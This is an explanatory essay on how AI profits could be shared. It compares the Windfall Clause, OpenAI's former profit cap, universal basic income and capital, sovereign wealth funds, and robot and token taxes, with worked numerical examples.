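# Sharing AI profits by ownership or by transfer: the Windfall Clause and its alternatives

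## Two ways to share the profits of AI

The profits of artificial intelligence (AI) go first to the people who own the companies, chips and data centres behind it. Everyone else can share in those profits in two ways. A society can spread the ownership of AI capital across the population, so that most people receive dividends directly. Or it can leave ownership where it is and pass on part of the owners' income through taxes or donations. There are many proposals of both kinds, including a pledge by AI firms to give away part of any enormous profit and public funds that would hold AI shares on behalf of every citizen. All of them respond to the worry that AI will shift income from workers to owners of capital.

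### Why the capital share matters

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software, company shares) rather than to workers. In the developed world it has historically ranged between 20 and 40 percent, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay on inequality after full automation.

Wages reach most households because nearly everyone has labour to sell, and nobody has much more of it than anybody else. As Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, each person has exactly one brain, and skills differ with schooling and background only within limits. People can accumulate capital indefinitely, however, and leave it to their children. Growiec and colleagues expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than ownership of other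 capital, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of firms dominate the market, and because a finished model can run on all the available hardware almost at once.

Economists often measure this kind of concentration with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It also has a concrete reading. Pick two people at random: the expected gap between them, as a fraction of the average holding, is twice the Gini. For the United States, Growiec and colleagues take three figures from Trammell and Patel:

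- 0.42 for income before redistribution
- 0.75 for wealth
- over 0.9 for publicly traded stock

On average, two randomly chosen Americans differ in income by about 84 percent of the mean income, and in stock holdings by more than 180 percent of the mean holding.

The stock figure is Trammell and Patel's own estimate, because they found no direct one. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of Americans owned 54 percent of the public stock that households held. The next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. If everyone within each group held the same amount, the Gini would be 0.90. Trammell and Patel don't call this a floor, but it is one (rounding aside), because evening out the holdings inside a group can only shrink the expected gap between two people. The wealth figure is less certain. They first used 0.83, from a UBS report that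 has since gone offline, and then replaced it with 0.75. The general picture does not depend on which figure is used. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put the bottom half's share of household wealth at under 3 percent and the top tenth's at 59 percent (Barr (2026), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

Concentrated ownership of an asset adds little to income inequality when the asset earns a small part of total income. Trammell and Patel point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, yet this barely affects the overall distribution of income. Ownership of capital matters more, and increasingly so as capital's share of income rises. As a toy example, suppose people rank in the same order by wages and by capital income, wages have a Gini of 0.3 (an invented figure), and capital income has a Gini of 0.75, the same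 as wealth. The Gini for total income is then the average of the two, weighted by their shares of income. It rises from about 0.44 when capital's share is 30 percent to 0.57 at 60 percent and 0.75 at 100 percent, although nobody's relative position among wage earners or among owners changes.

Whether the capital share will rise depends on whether AI replaces human work or only assists it. On the standard view of economic history, capital and labour have complemented each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so when owners accumulate more hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. Growiec and colleagues use the same logic in their model, where output requires both physical capital, including chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI can supply. As long as some essential tasks still need a person, human work stays scarce and well paid, and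 the capital share settles below 100 percent. Once AI can do every essential task, hardware becomes the bottleneck, and the share of income going to its owners climbs towards 100 percent. The distribution of income before taxes and transfers then approaches the distribution of capital.

Trammell and Patel calculate that this would give the United States an income Gini of around 0.75 even if everyone's wealth had the same composition. They think the real figure would be higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which gain little from automation, while richer ones hold company shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Their longer-run forecast, in which inequality grows without bound, needs more assumptions. Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Dos Capital*, lists several: that private property claims hold at any scale,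 that people keep investing sensibly among minds more capable than their own, and that governments never do much progressive redistribution. The schemes below would change that last assumption.

Recent American data show income shifting from labour to capital, but it is not clear that AI caused the shift. The labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs* (2026)). It had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century (Reuters, *Fed's Barr* (2026)). But the decline goes back decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among its causes. Trammell and Patel add that the capital share is lower and flatter for the whole economy than for nonfarm business, the sector that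 the 53.0 percent figure covers. Barr said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI will narrow inequality. He cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18 percent. Those who had done worst without AI gained the most.

So the case for planning how to share AI profits depends on whether AI replaces labour broadly. If it does, something other than wages will have to distribute most income, whereas wages will continue to do so if AI stays a tool.

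### The main schemes

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It can be funded in different ways, but the versions discussed here use taxes. No country has adopted a UBI permanently, though several have run pilots.

Universal basic capital (UBC) means giving everyone income-producing assets, such as shares in AI firms or an index fund, so that people receive the returns as owners. Most designs limit what people may do with the assets. Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to sell their allotment or buy other people's, because ownership would otherwise concentrate again.

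A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that holds assets and spends or pays out their returns. Alaska's pays residents a dividend, and Norway's helps finance public services.

Spreading the ownership of AI firms is one kind of predistribution, which is policy that changes who earns market income rather than correcting incomes afterwards. Huang and Manning (2025), in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, describe predistribution as preventing inequality by giving people equal access to the resources that generate income. They include shares and public funds, but also schooling, AI training, electricity and access to computing power.

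### What separates one scheme from another

Schemes for sharing AI profits can differ in several independent ways. People often combine these into a single choice between acting before the profits arrive (*ex ante*) and acting after (*ex post*), but it helps to ask three separate questions about any scheme.

A claim on profits can be established long before it pays out. A person who receives shares today has a claim from today but may wait years for a dividend. A legislature that taxes this year's profits to fund this year's payments establishes the claim and pays it at about the same time, and can change the terms next year.

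Schemes for sharing AI profits can give recipients income only, or control as well. An ordinary share carries both an income right (a claim on part of the profits) and a control right (a vote on what the firm does). A scheme can provide income without control by paying cash or issuing non-voting shares, although holders of non-voting shares still own part of the firm.

Each person, the state, or an intermediary such as a foundation may hold the claim. Under Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of June 2026, the state would hold it. The American public would own a 50 percent stake in AI companies, and the companies would contribute to a sovereign wealth fund (Hale (2026), in *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). Citizens would own the stake as they own a national park, without individual shares to vote or sell.

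The table gives the typical answers, including the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI firm to donate part of its profits if they become a very large share of world output.

| Scheme | When someone fixes the claim | When it pays | Rights | Who holds the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall Clause | When the firm signs | Only if profits become enormous | Income | A foundation or similar body |
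| Tax-funded UBI | When lawmakers set the tax and the payment | From the first payment | Income | Each person, as far as the law provides |
| Sovereign wealth fund | When the fund acquires shares | When the fund pays out or the state spends | Income for citizens, votes for the state | The state |
| UBC | When people receive shares | When firms pay dividends | Income, plus votes if the shares carry them | Each person |

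### Ordering the schemes by control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) orders the main proposals by how much control over capital each would give citizens. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here includes robots able to do physical work.) The order does not depend on how the state raises the money or how much it raises, so a scheme's place in it does not show how generous the scheme is.

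Philanthropy gives recipients the least control over capital, since owners choose whether to give and recipients have no say. UBI comes next. Its recipients control capital only as voters already do, by electing politicians who can tax and regulate firms within their jurisdiction. A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote at company meetings and keep receiving dividends even if the company moves abroad, where the state can't tax it. Under UBC, citizens hold these shareholder rights directly rather than through a government.

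Trammell and Ho also take UBC to an extreme, in which each citizen would own particular machines fitted with a device to redirect them, shut them down or destroy them. They concede that this may sound cartoonish, but it illustrates the difference between two kinds of control, a legal right to vote on a machine's use and a physical ability to stop it.

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ordering is not this tidy, because control has several dimensions. Suppose a country's citizens together own a third of an AI company. If each of them holds a tiny stake, no single vote will change anything, and few will bother to vote. If a democratically run fund holds the same third and uses its votes aggressively, it may well shape what the company does, and the citizens may have more say through the fund than they would as scattered shareholders. But they would lose independence, because the fund's managers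 might ignore them. Control also depends on the details of corporate governance. For example, shares may carry no votes, or small shareholders may have a veto over certain decisions.

Trammell and Ho nevertheless maintain that any state fund or UBC unambiguously confers more control than UBI does. This is easy to accept for a fund that votes its shares. If a fund holds only non-voting shares, or never votes, the only extra control is a claim on dividends that survives the company's departure. That claim has some value, but it gives the fund little say in what the company does.

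### Early promises and early cash

"Before" and "after" describe timing, while "ownership" and "transfer" describe what people receive. Many proposals pair ownership with "before" and transfers with "after", but two cases don't fit this pattern.

The Windfall Clause is a transfer that a firm agrees to in advance. A firm that signs it commits to the transfer before the profits exist, possibly decades before, which is as early as any plan to hand out shares. But the money arrives late, if at all, and it is a donation out of the owners' income. The owners still own the whole firm and cast all the votes. Huang and Manning group the clause with UBI as a reactive approach, which makes sense given when the money moves, though a classification based on when the firm signs would put it with plans to hand out shares.

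The other case is a basic income that starts early. A tax-funded UBI is a transfer and does not immediately change who owns capital, but people can save it. Trammell and Ho observe that recipients could buy bonds, voting or non-voting shares, or even a family farm. Someone who saved $100 a month and earned 5 percent a year would have about $15,500 after ten years. If enough people did this while they still had wages to live on, the payments would spread ownership, and Huang and Manning accept that a UBI begun early enough could count as predistribution. However, recipients might choose not to buy any capital. The starting date also matters a great deal, because payments that began after wages had collapsed would go mostly on rent and food.

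## How the Windfall Clause would work

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop machines far more capable than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity. He thought a company could follow this principle and still make its investors rich if it kept its profits up to a very high annual ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars, and shared anything above that with everyone.

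*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a promise could be written as a contract between an AI firm and a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it for the common good. The firm would owe a larger share of its pre-tax profit as that profit grew relative to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

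### What a firm would owe

The clause works like an income tax with brackets, where each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. In their example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of GWP | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion | Amount owed |
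| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | First $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | Next $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | Last $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit. That is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018. If ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49.

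The 1 percent bracket raises little money and isn't meant to raise much. A typical Fortune 500 company already gives away about 1 percent of its pre-tax earnings. Small early payments would give the distributor practice and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never intended the promise to be binding.

In 2018 no technology firm would have owed anything. Apple, the most profitable of them, earned about $60 billion when GWP was about $86 trillion, which put it below the 0.1 percent threshold. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco exceeded it. The thresholds change with GWP. If GWP is $120 trillion, payments start at a profit of $120 billion, and the 20 percent rate starts at $1.2 trillion. A firm earning $200 billion that year would owe only $800 million, or 0.4 percent of its profit.

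The brackets also apply to each firm separately, so these rates would raise very little if profits were spread over a dozen large companies. A single firm earning 10 percent of GWP would owe about 18 percent of its profit. Ten firms earning 1 percent of GWP each would together earn the same amount but owe only 0.9 percent of it. O'Keefe and colleagues have the first case in mind, since they think AI may tend towards a global monopoly or a small group of dominant firms.

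The report leaves open who gets the money, but it sketches three kinds of distributor: a fund whose expert managers make grants to whatever improves global welfare most cheaply, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a group of teams using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. O'Keefe and colleagues would not spend everything on a basic income, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good per dollar than giving people cash.

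### Why a firm might sign

The promise costs little when a firm makes it, because the firm will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it then owes $488.12 billion a year forever. They discount future payments at 10 percent a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. The expected present cost is about $649 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

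That figure is too low, even on its own assumptions. The calculation multiplies a payment *t* years away by 0.9 to the power *t*, whereas discounting at 10 percent normally means multiplying by 1/1.1 to the power *t*. The difference is tiny for one year but compounds over 41. The usual formula gives about $1.1 billion.

The cost depends much more on the assumptions than on the formula. Raising the chance of a windfall from 1 to 10 percent makes the cost ten times as high. If the chance stays at 1 percent but payments begin 10 years after signing instead of 41, the cost is about $21 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive because a firm that expects a windfall has much more to lose by signing. They also infer that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon, which means the firms easiest to recruit may be the least likely to pay.

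In return for this cost, a signatory would gain goodwill from customers and find it easier to recruit researchers who care about how their employer behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one. The clause might also protect a firm from hostile regulation or expropriation, particularly abroad, where host governments could receive part of the windfall. These benefits would start at signing, decades before any large payment. They are plausible, but nobody has measured them for a promise of this kind. People who doubt the firm will ever pay may also give it little credit for signing.

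Directors also need to be legally free to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American corporations are incorporated. Its courts usually defer to directors' business judgement but expect gifts to be "reasonable", and they take the federal limit on deductible corporate donations, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm would owe more than 10 percent of its profit once that profit exceeded about 1.9 percent of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost at signing, as courts do with stock options. Facebook, for example, gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million, and they eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. Shareholders would also have only about three years from signing to sue. The argument seems sound if a firm has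 only a remote chance of a windfall, but weaker if its directors tell investors that transformative AI is close.

### When rivals would all join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives firms a different reason to join, which is that a clause could make the race to build advanced AI less dangerous for them.

The model extends an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the winner is the firm with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster, which would leave everyone with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much firms mind losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

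If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the runner-up can still win by cutting its safety to more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level at which the runner-up wouldn't benefit from doing this. That level is Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster.

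A Windfall Clause changes this because the winner gives a share τ of the prize to causes that the losers also value to some degree. Let *d* measure how much firms dislike the donations, where 0 means they value donated money as much as their own winnings and 1 means they consider it as bad as a disaster. Enmity then falls to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). In the example, suppose the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.3. The leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.68. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.58, even though it donates half of what it wins. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to about 0.41. Both gain because a shared disaster is less likely.

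If firms pledge the whole prize, no firm gains by undercutting and they all choose full safety. Bova and colleagues find that firms choosing a clause before they know who is ahead will accept even this total pledge, provided *d* is no greater than 1 minus the payoff they would expect without a clause. In their main example, with two firms, capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and enmity of 0.5, the limit on *d* is about 0.4. More competitors, more evenly matched competitors or higher enmity make the race more dangerous, which lowers the payoff without a clause and so raises the limit. They therefore find that firms have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

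Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would want to leave the clause once they learned one another's capabilities. They conclude that firms rarely would, which looks too strong. When the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway, the clause can't make it safer and only costs it money. Their analysis includes this case but doesn't report how often it arises. Their assumptions imply that it is common. In the two-firm example, the leader is that far ahead about 56 percent of the time. So in the model, firms have good reason to sign while the race is close or its order unknown, but a leader that far ahead has no reason to stay, and it is the firm most likely to earn a windfall.

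The result also depends on the clause taking effect only if every competitor signs, a condition that the 2020 proposal lacks. Under this condition, no firm has to give up profits while its rivals keep theirs, but a single holdout, perhaps in another country, can stop the clause from taking effect. Bova and colleagues also assume that there is only one winner, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the winner keeps its word.

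### Objections and replies

Unless every firm has to sign, investors may prefer firms that haven't, and the clause would then handicap the firms most willing to share. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash. The firm could still sell new investors preferred shares whose claim on windfall profits ranks above the distributor's, so the promise would not deter them. The cost would fall on existing owners and, to some extent, on the distributor. This arrangement might also require changing the company's charter. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the project may not be worth pursuing if the bad incentives are unavoidable.

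Firms might also sign the clause and then try to avoid paying. They could move profits to a subsidiary or parent company, but the clause can bind the whole corporate group and count its profits together. They could quickly pay the money out as dividends, but a company can legally pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities, including a binding debt to the distributor. Or they could sell their AI to a firm that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

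It is harder to stop a firm from keeping its reported profit low by spending heavily, for example on unnecessary equipment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the obligation on the firm's stock market value, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But the firm could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

All these safeguards need a court that can enforce them, and a firm earning several percent of world output might overpower one by outspending the distributor or by bribing and threatening officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would give the firm an advantage in litigation. They admit that none of this guarantees the rule of law. The same problem would affect a tax, though a government, unlike a private distributor, has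 police.

Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and probably better compliance, and a private contract can't prevent a state from taxing anyway. But they argue that a firm will find it harder to lobby away a promise it has already made than a tax proposed after it has become rich. They also argue that a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, whereas a distributor can pay people anywhere. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, adds that supporters need to persuade only individual firms, not political majorities. The worldwide reach is the strongest of these points, because most countries will not host a firm that earns a windfall and so will have little to tax. For a country that does host one, an early tax law could do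 much of what the clause does, if the legislature would pass it.

### Profits without control

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their clause shares the profits of AI but not control over it. They say they largely avoided the question of who should control advanced AI, and hope that discussing the profits first will help answer it later. Even if the firm paid in shares, those shares would carry no votes. This is partly because a Delaware board that hands over control of a company generally has to seek the best price for shareholders, so giving a controlling stake to a charity would invite a legal challenge.

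### OpenAI's profit cap

No such clause was in force when O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it, so their claim that it would last rests on legal argument. The closest real promise they discuss is OpenAI's cap on investor returns. They disclose that OpenAI employed O'Keefe and helped fund the report.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a "capped-profit" company in 2019 to raise billions of dollars for computing power. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor and expected later caps to be lower. By 2021 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cap as "single digits", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post.

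This promise was much stronger than the Windfall Clause if OpenAI became successful enough. The illustrative clause never takes more than half of an extra dollar of profit, whereas the cap sent every dollar above an investor's limit to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and employees.

The cap lasted about six and a half years. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that replaced it with ordinary shares, whose value has no upper limit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than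 ten times as high after 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra stake as "significant" but doesn't give its size.

Suppose an investor put in $10 million and the holding would be worth $5 billion uncapped. Under the old 100-times cap, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $4 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor keeps the full $5 billion, and the Foundation's gain comes from its own stake.

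The Foundation did get something in exchange. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the Foundation would have major resources before artificial general intelligence arrives, and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and protection against AI risks. Under the cap, the Foundation might have waited decades for money, or received none if OpenAI had been only moderately successful. It also appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, which is far more control than the Windfall Clause would give anyone.

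Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the price was much too low. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he argues that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion, and he expects the new structure to weaken its control too. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. Whether he is right depends on how likely enormous profits are, because the old arrangement was worth most if they occurred. But the Windfall Clause is meant only for enormous profits, and the Foundation has probably ended up with a smaller share of those than the cap would have given it, unless the warrant is very large.

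The legal defences in the 2020 report would not have prevented this, because they protect the distributor against a firm that refuses to pay and against shareholders who sue. In OpenAI's case, the nonprofit's own board unanimously approved the exchange. A distributor independent of the firm would be harder to persuade, but it too could accept a guaranteed sum now instead of a much larger one that might never come. The main outside check on OpenAI came from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who held talks with the company for nearly a year and obtained several changes before the restructuring went through.

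## When a tax-funded income and a share in AI firms pay the same

A profits tax does roughly what the Windfall Clause does by contract, but a government can impose it without the firm's consent. The government still has to choose what to tax. Most proposals for AI would tax robots and other hardware, AI services (often through a "token tax", a charge on the small units of text that a language model processes and generates), or income from capital in general.

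### Robot taxes in a partly automated economy

The theory of robot taxes deals with machines that replace some workers and help others. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022), robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. A "robot" is any input with these two effects, so it could be software.

The government would like to tax non-routine workers and support routine ones, but it can see only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is too generous to low earners, non-routine workers, who are paid more per hour, can cut their hours, earn what a routine worker earns and collect the same support. A robot tax makes this less attractive. Firms buy fewer robots, which narrows the wage gap, so a non-routine worker has to work longer to reach a routine worker's income. The government can then give routine workers more support.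 However, output falls because firms use fewer robots than would be efficient.

On this reasoning, the best robot tax is small and temporary. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) fit the model to American data in the working paper behind that article, revised in December 2020. The best tax on robot purchases in their model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the one after, and then zero. The tax helps people who chose a routine occupation before automation and can't switch. Once they retire, the government does better by encouraging young people to learn non-routine skills. If robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, the tax starts at 5.7 percent and is almost gone by the second decade.

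Other estimates are no larger. The working paper *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2018) includes manual workers who earn less than routine workers and whom robots don't replace. A robot tax then narrows the wage gap at the top but widens the one at the bottom. The best rate is 1.8 percent if nobody can change occupation, with a benefit worth $21.14 per person per year, and 0.86 percent if people can, with a benefit of $9.22. In the published version (Thuemmel, 2023), it is best to subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they get cheaper, but the extra gain from treating robots differently from other equipment is close to zero. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimate a rate of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, by Nakatani and Miyamoto, finds that the best long-run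 rate is zero because a tax would deter investment.

None of this applies well to AI that can do everybody's job, because in the model of Rebelo and colleagues workers can always move into non-routine work, and in the long run they all do. If AI took that work too, there would be no wage gap left to narrow. A government might still tax robots, but its purpose would be to collect money from their owners.

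### Taxing capital without discouraging it

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an economy in which labour's share of output approaches zero. The most a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, then also approaches zero. They would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces, and they are wary of taxing capital.

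Their reason is the difference between a normal return, which is the least that makes an investment worthwhile to investors, and a rent, which is anything above that. Suppose investors need 10 percent, and a firm can spend 100 on a data centre that brings in 110 a year later. A 20 percent tax on the profit of 10 leaves investors with 108, a return of only 8 percent, so the firm doesn't build it. Suppose instead that the firm can deduct the whole 100 from its other taxable profits at once. It saves 20 in tax now and pays 22 next year. Investors put in 80 and get back 88, which is still a 10 percent return, so the firm builds it. If the data centre brings in 150 instead, the government pays 20 now and receives 30 later.

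With full deduction, the government bears a fifth of the data centre's cost and takes a fifth of the proceeds, just as if it had bought a fifth of the data centre. Korinek and Lockwood warn that this is difficult in practice, because the government has to share losses as fully as gains, and a very high profit may be a reward for risk rather than a rent.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same test to AI taxes. An annual tax on robots or computing hardware is a tax on capital and would discourage building them. A token tax on consumers is a tax on consumption, and they would exempt businesses from it. A constant consumption tax also collects from people who are already rich when they spend. At a rate of 25 percent, it has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. But it collects little from owners who reinvest nearly everything or AI systems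 that accumulate resources for themselves. For those cases, they turn to a tax on AI capital, at about 4 percent a year in the simplest version of their model and 11 percent in a variant with different preferences and rapid growth.

Token taxes became a political proposal in 2026. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists a charge per token proposed by the investor Mark Cuban, a 10 percent surcharge on token bills proposed by Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo, and a 3 percent levy on revenue proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A fixed charge per token looks like the worst of these. Providers decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they can lower the count. Token prices also fall quickly, which raises the effective tax rate. A charge of $1 per million tokens is a 10 percent tax when a million tokens cost $10, and a 100 percent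 tax when they cost $1. A percentage of the bill avoids both problems, but if it applies only to domestic providers, customers have a reason to switch to foreign ones.

### The same incomes with different owners

Growiec and colleagues also compare taxes with UBC in their model, in which hardware becomes the bottleneck once AI can do every essential task. All income goes to hardware owners (share π<sub>K</sub>), workers (π<sub>H</sub>) and AI software owners (π<sub>AI</sub>). When hardware is the bottleneck, π<sub>K</sub> approaches 1 and the other two shares approach 0.

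At that point only capital income matters. If the government taxes it at a rate τ and pays the revenue out equally as UBI, everyone keeps 1 − τ of their capital income and receives the same payment. The income gap between any two people therefore shrinks by the fraction τ. A 20 percent tax, for example, lowers a Gini coefficient of 0.75 to 0.60. UBC that spreads a fifth of all capital equally has the same effect on incomes. At 100 percent, everyone has the same income under either policy.

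Ownership still differs, because the tax leaves the capital with the same people as before. Wossnig's simulation suggests how large this difference could become. Without any policy, the Gini coefficient for wealth settles at about 0.63. An income tax that funds a UBI lowers it only to 0.58, while a wealth tax that owners pay partly in shares to the state lowers it to about 0.15. Wossnig treats the size of the fall to 0.15 as an upper bound, because the simulation assumes that shares change hands at book value and that these transfers don't affect their price.

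Growiec and colleagues also claim that UBI, leaving aside how the government funds it, is neutral for inequality. That is true of the variance of incomes in money terms, but not of relative measures. If two people have incomes of 50 and 150 and each receives another 100, the gap is still 100, but the Gini falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini would be "slightly affected", but in this example it halves. The variance in their own formula would also fall, because the formula first divides each income by the average.

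They are most pessimistic about the token tax. It may reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a capital tax, because so few people own AI software. But if π<sub>AI</sub> shrinks towards zero, there is less and less software income to tax. This conclusion depends on software becoming abundant while hardware stays scarce. Wossnig assumes nearly the opposite, that competition drives down the return on hardware because anyone can rent similar chips, while the owners of the best models charge a lasting markup worth about an eighth of output. A tax on AI revenue would then keep its value. Wossnig concedes that the markup is a forecast, since the leading laboratories were still losing money in mid-2026. Until it is clearer whether software or hardware will be scarce, a tax on all capital income looks safer than a tax on either one alone.

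### One firm and ten citizens

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and ten citizens own none of it. The government could tax the profit at 20 percent and divide the money equally, which gives each citizen 2. Or it could give the citizens 20 percent of the shares in equal parts. If the firm pays out all its profit and owes no other tax, each citizen again gets 2. Existing owners keep 80 either way. If investors want a return of 5 percent, the firm is worth 2,000 before either policy, and either policy costs the owners 400.

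The two claims come apart when any of several conditions changes.

| What changes | Tax pays each citizen | Shares pay each citizen | Better for citizens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm moves beyond the tax authority's reach | 0 | 2 | Shares |
| The firm retains all its profit | 2 | No cash, but about 2 in share value | Tax, for anyone who needs cash |
| The firm sells new shares, and its profit rises to 125 | 2.50 | 2 | Tax |
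| The firm makes a loss | 0 | 0 | Neither that year |
| Parliament halves the tax | 1 | 2 | Shares |
| Citizens sell their shares and spend the money | 2 | 0 from then on | Tax |
| Profit triples, and the state buys its stake afterwards | 6 | 6, minus 6 to finance the purchase | Tax |

When an AI company moves its profits abroad, citizens' shares keep their value only if they are shares in the parent company. If citizens own part of a local subsidiary, the parent can charge it licence fees until it has no profit left. These fees also let the company avoid corporate tax. Wossnig finds that corporate, robot and token taxes largely miss the profits in a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom. In the simulation, a levy on AI revenue earned in the country works, and so does a tax on the licence fees as they leave. A country can use either to tax a foreign AI company even if it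 can't get shares in it.

AI companies usually retain their profits instead of paying dividends, as the tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (August 2026), so a state would have to sell shares to pay its citizens. He worries that it might end up with no revenue. The example suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for a growing firm. If the firm earns 5 percent on the profits it reinvests, the state can sell shares worth 20 every year and still hold shares worth 400. The payments don't grow or run out, though the state's stake falls from 20 percent of the company to about 12 percent after ten years.

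When the firm sells new shares at a fair price, citizens lose nothing. If a firm worth 100 raises 25 this way, their stake falls from 20 percent to 16 percent but is still worth 20. The tax pays more because it also applies to profits on the new investors' money, which may lead some of them to invest elsewhere. If the firm gives the new shares away or sells them cheaply to insiders, existing shareholders lose.

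When an AI firm makes a loss, its shares fall in value, though shareholders don't have to cover the loss themselves. Tax revenue usually falls too, because tax law usually lets a firm deduct past losses from later profits. A loss of 100 this year can make the next 100 of profit tax-free. The choice between shares and a tax matters more when a firm fails because a rival has overtaken it. Its shares become worthless, but the tax also applies to the rival's profits. In an industry where the leader may change, citizens who rely on shares need a stake in many firms, including ones that don't exist yet.

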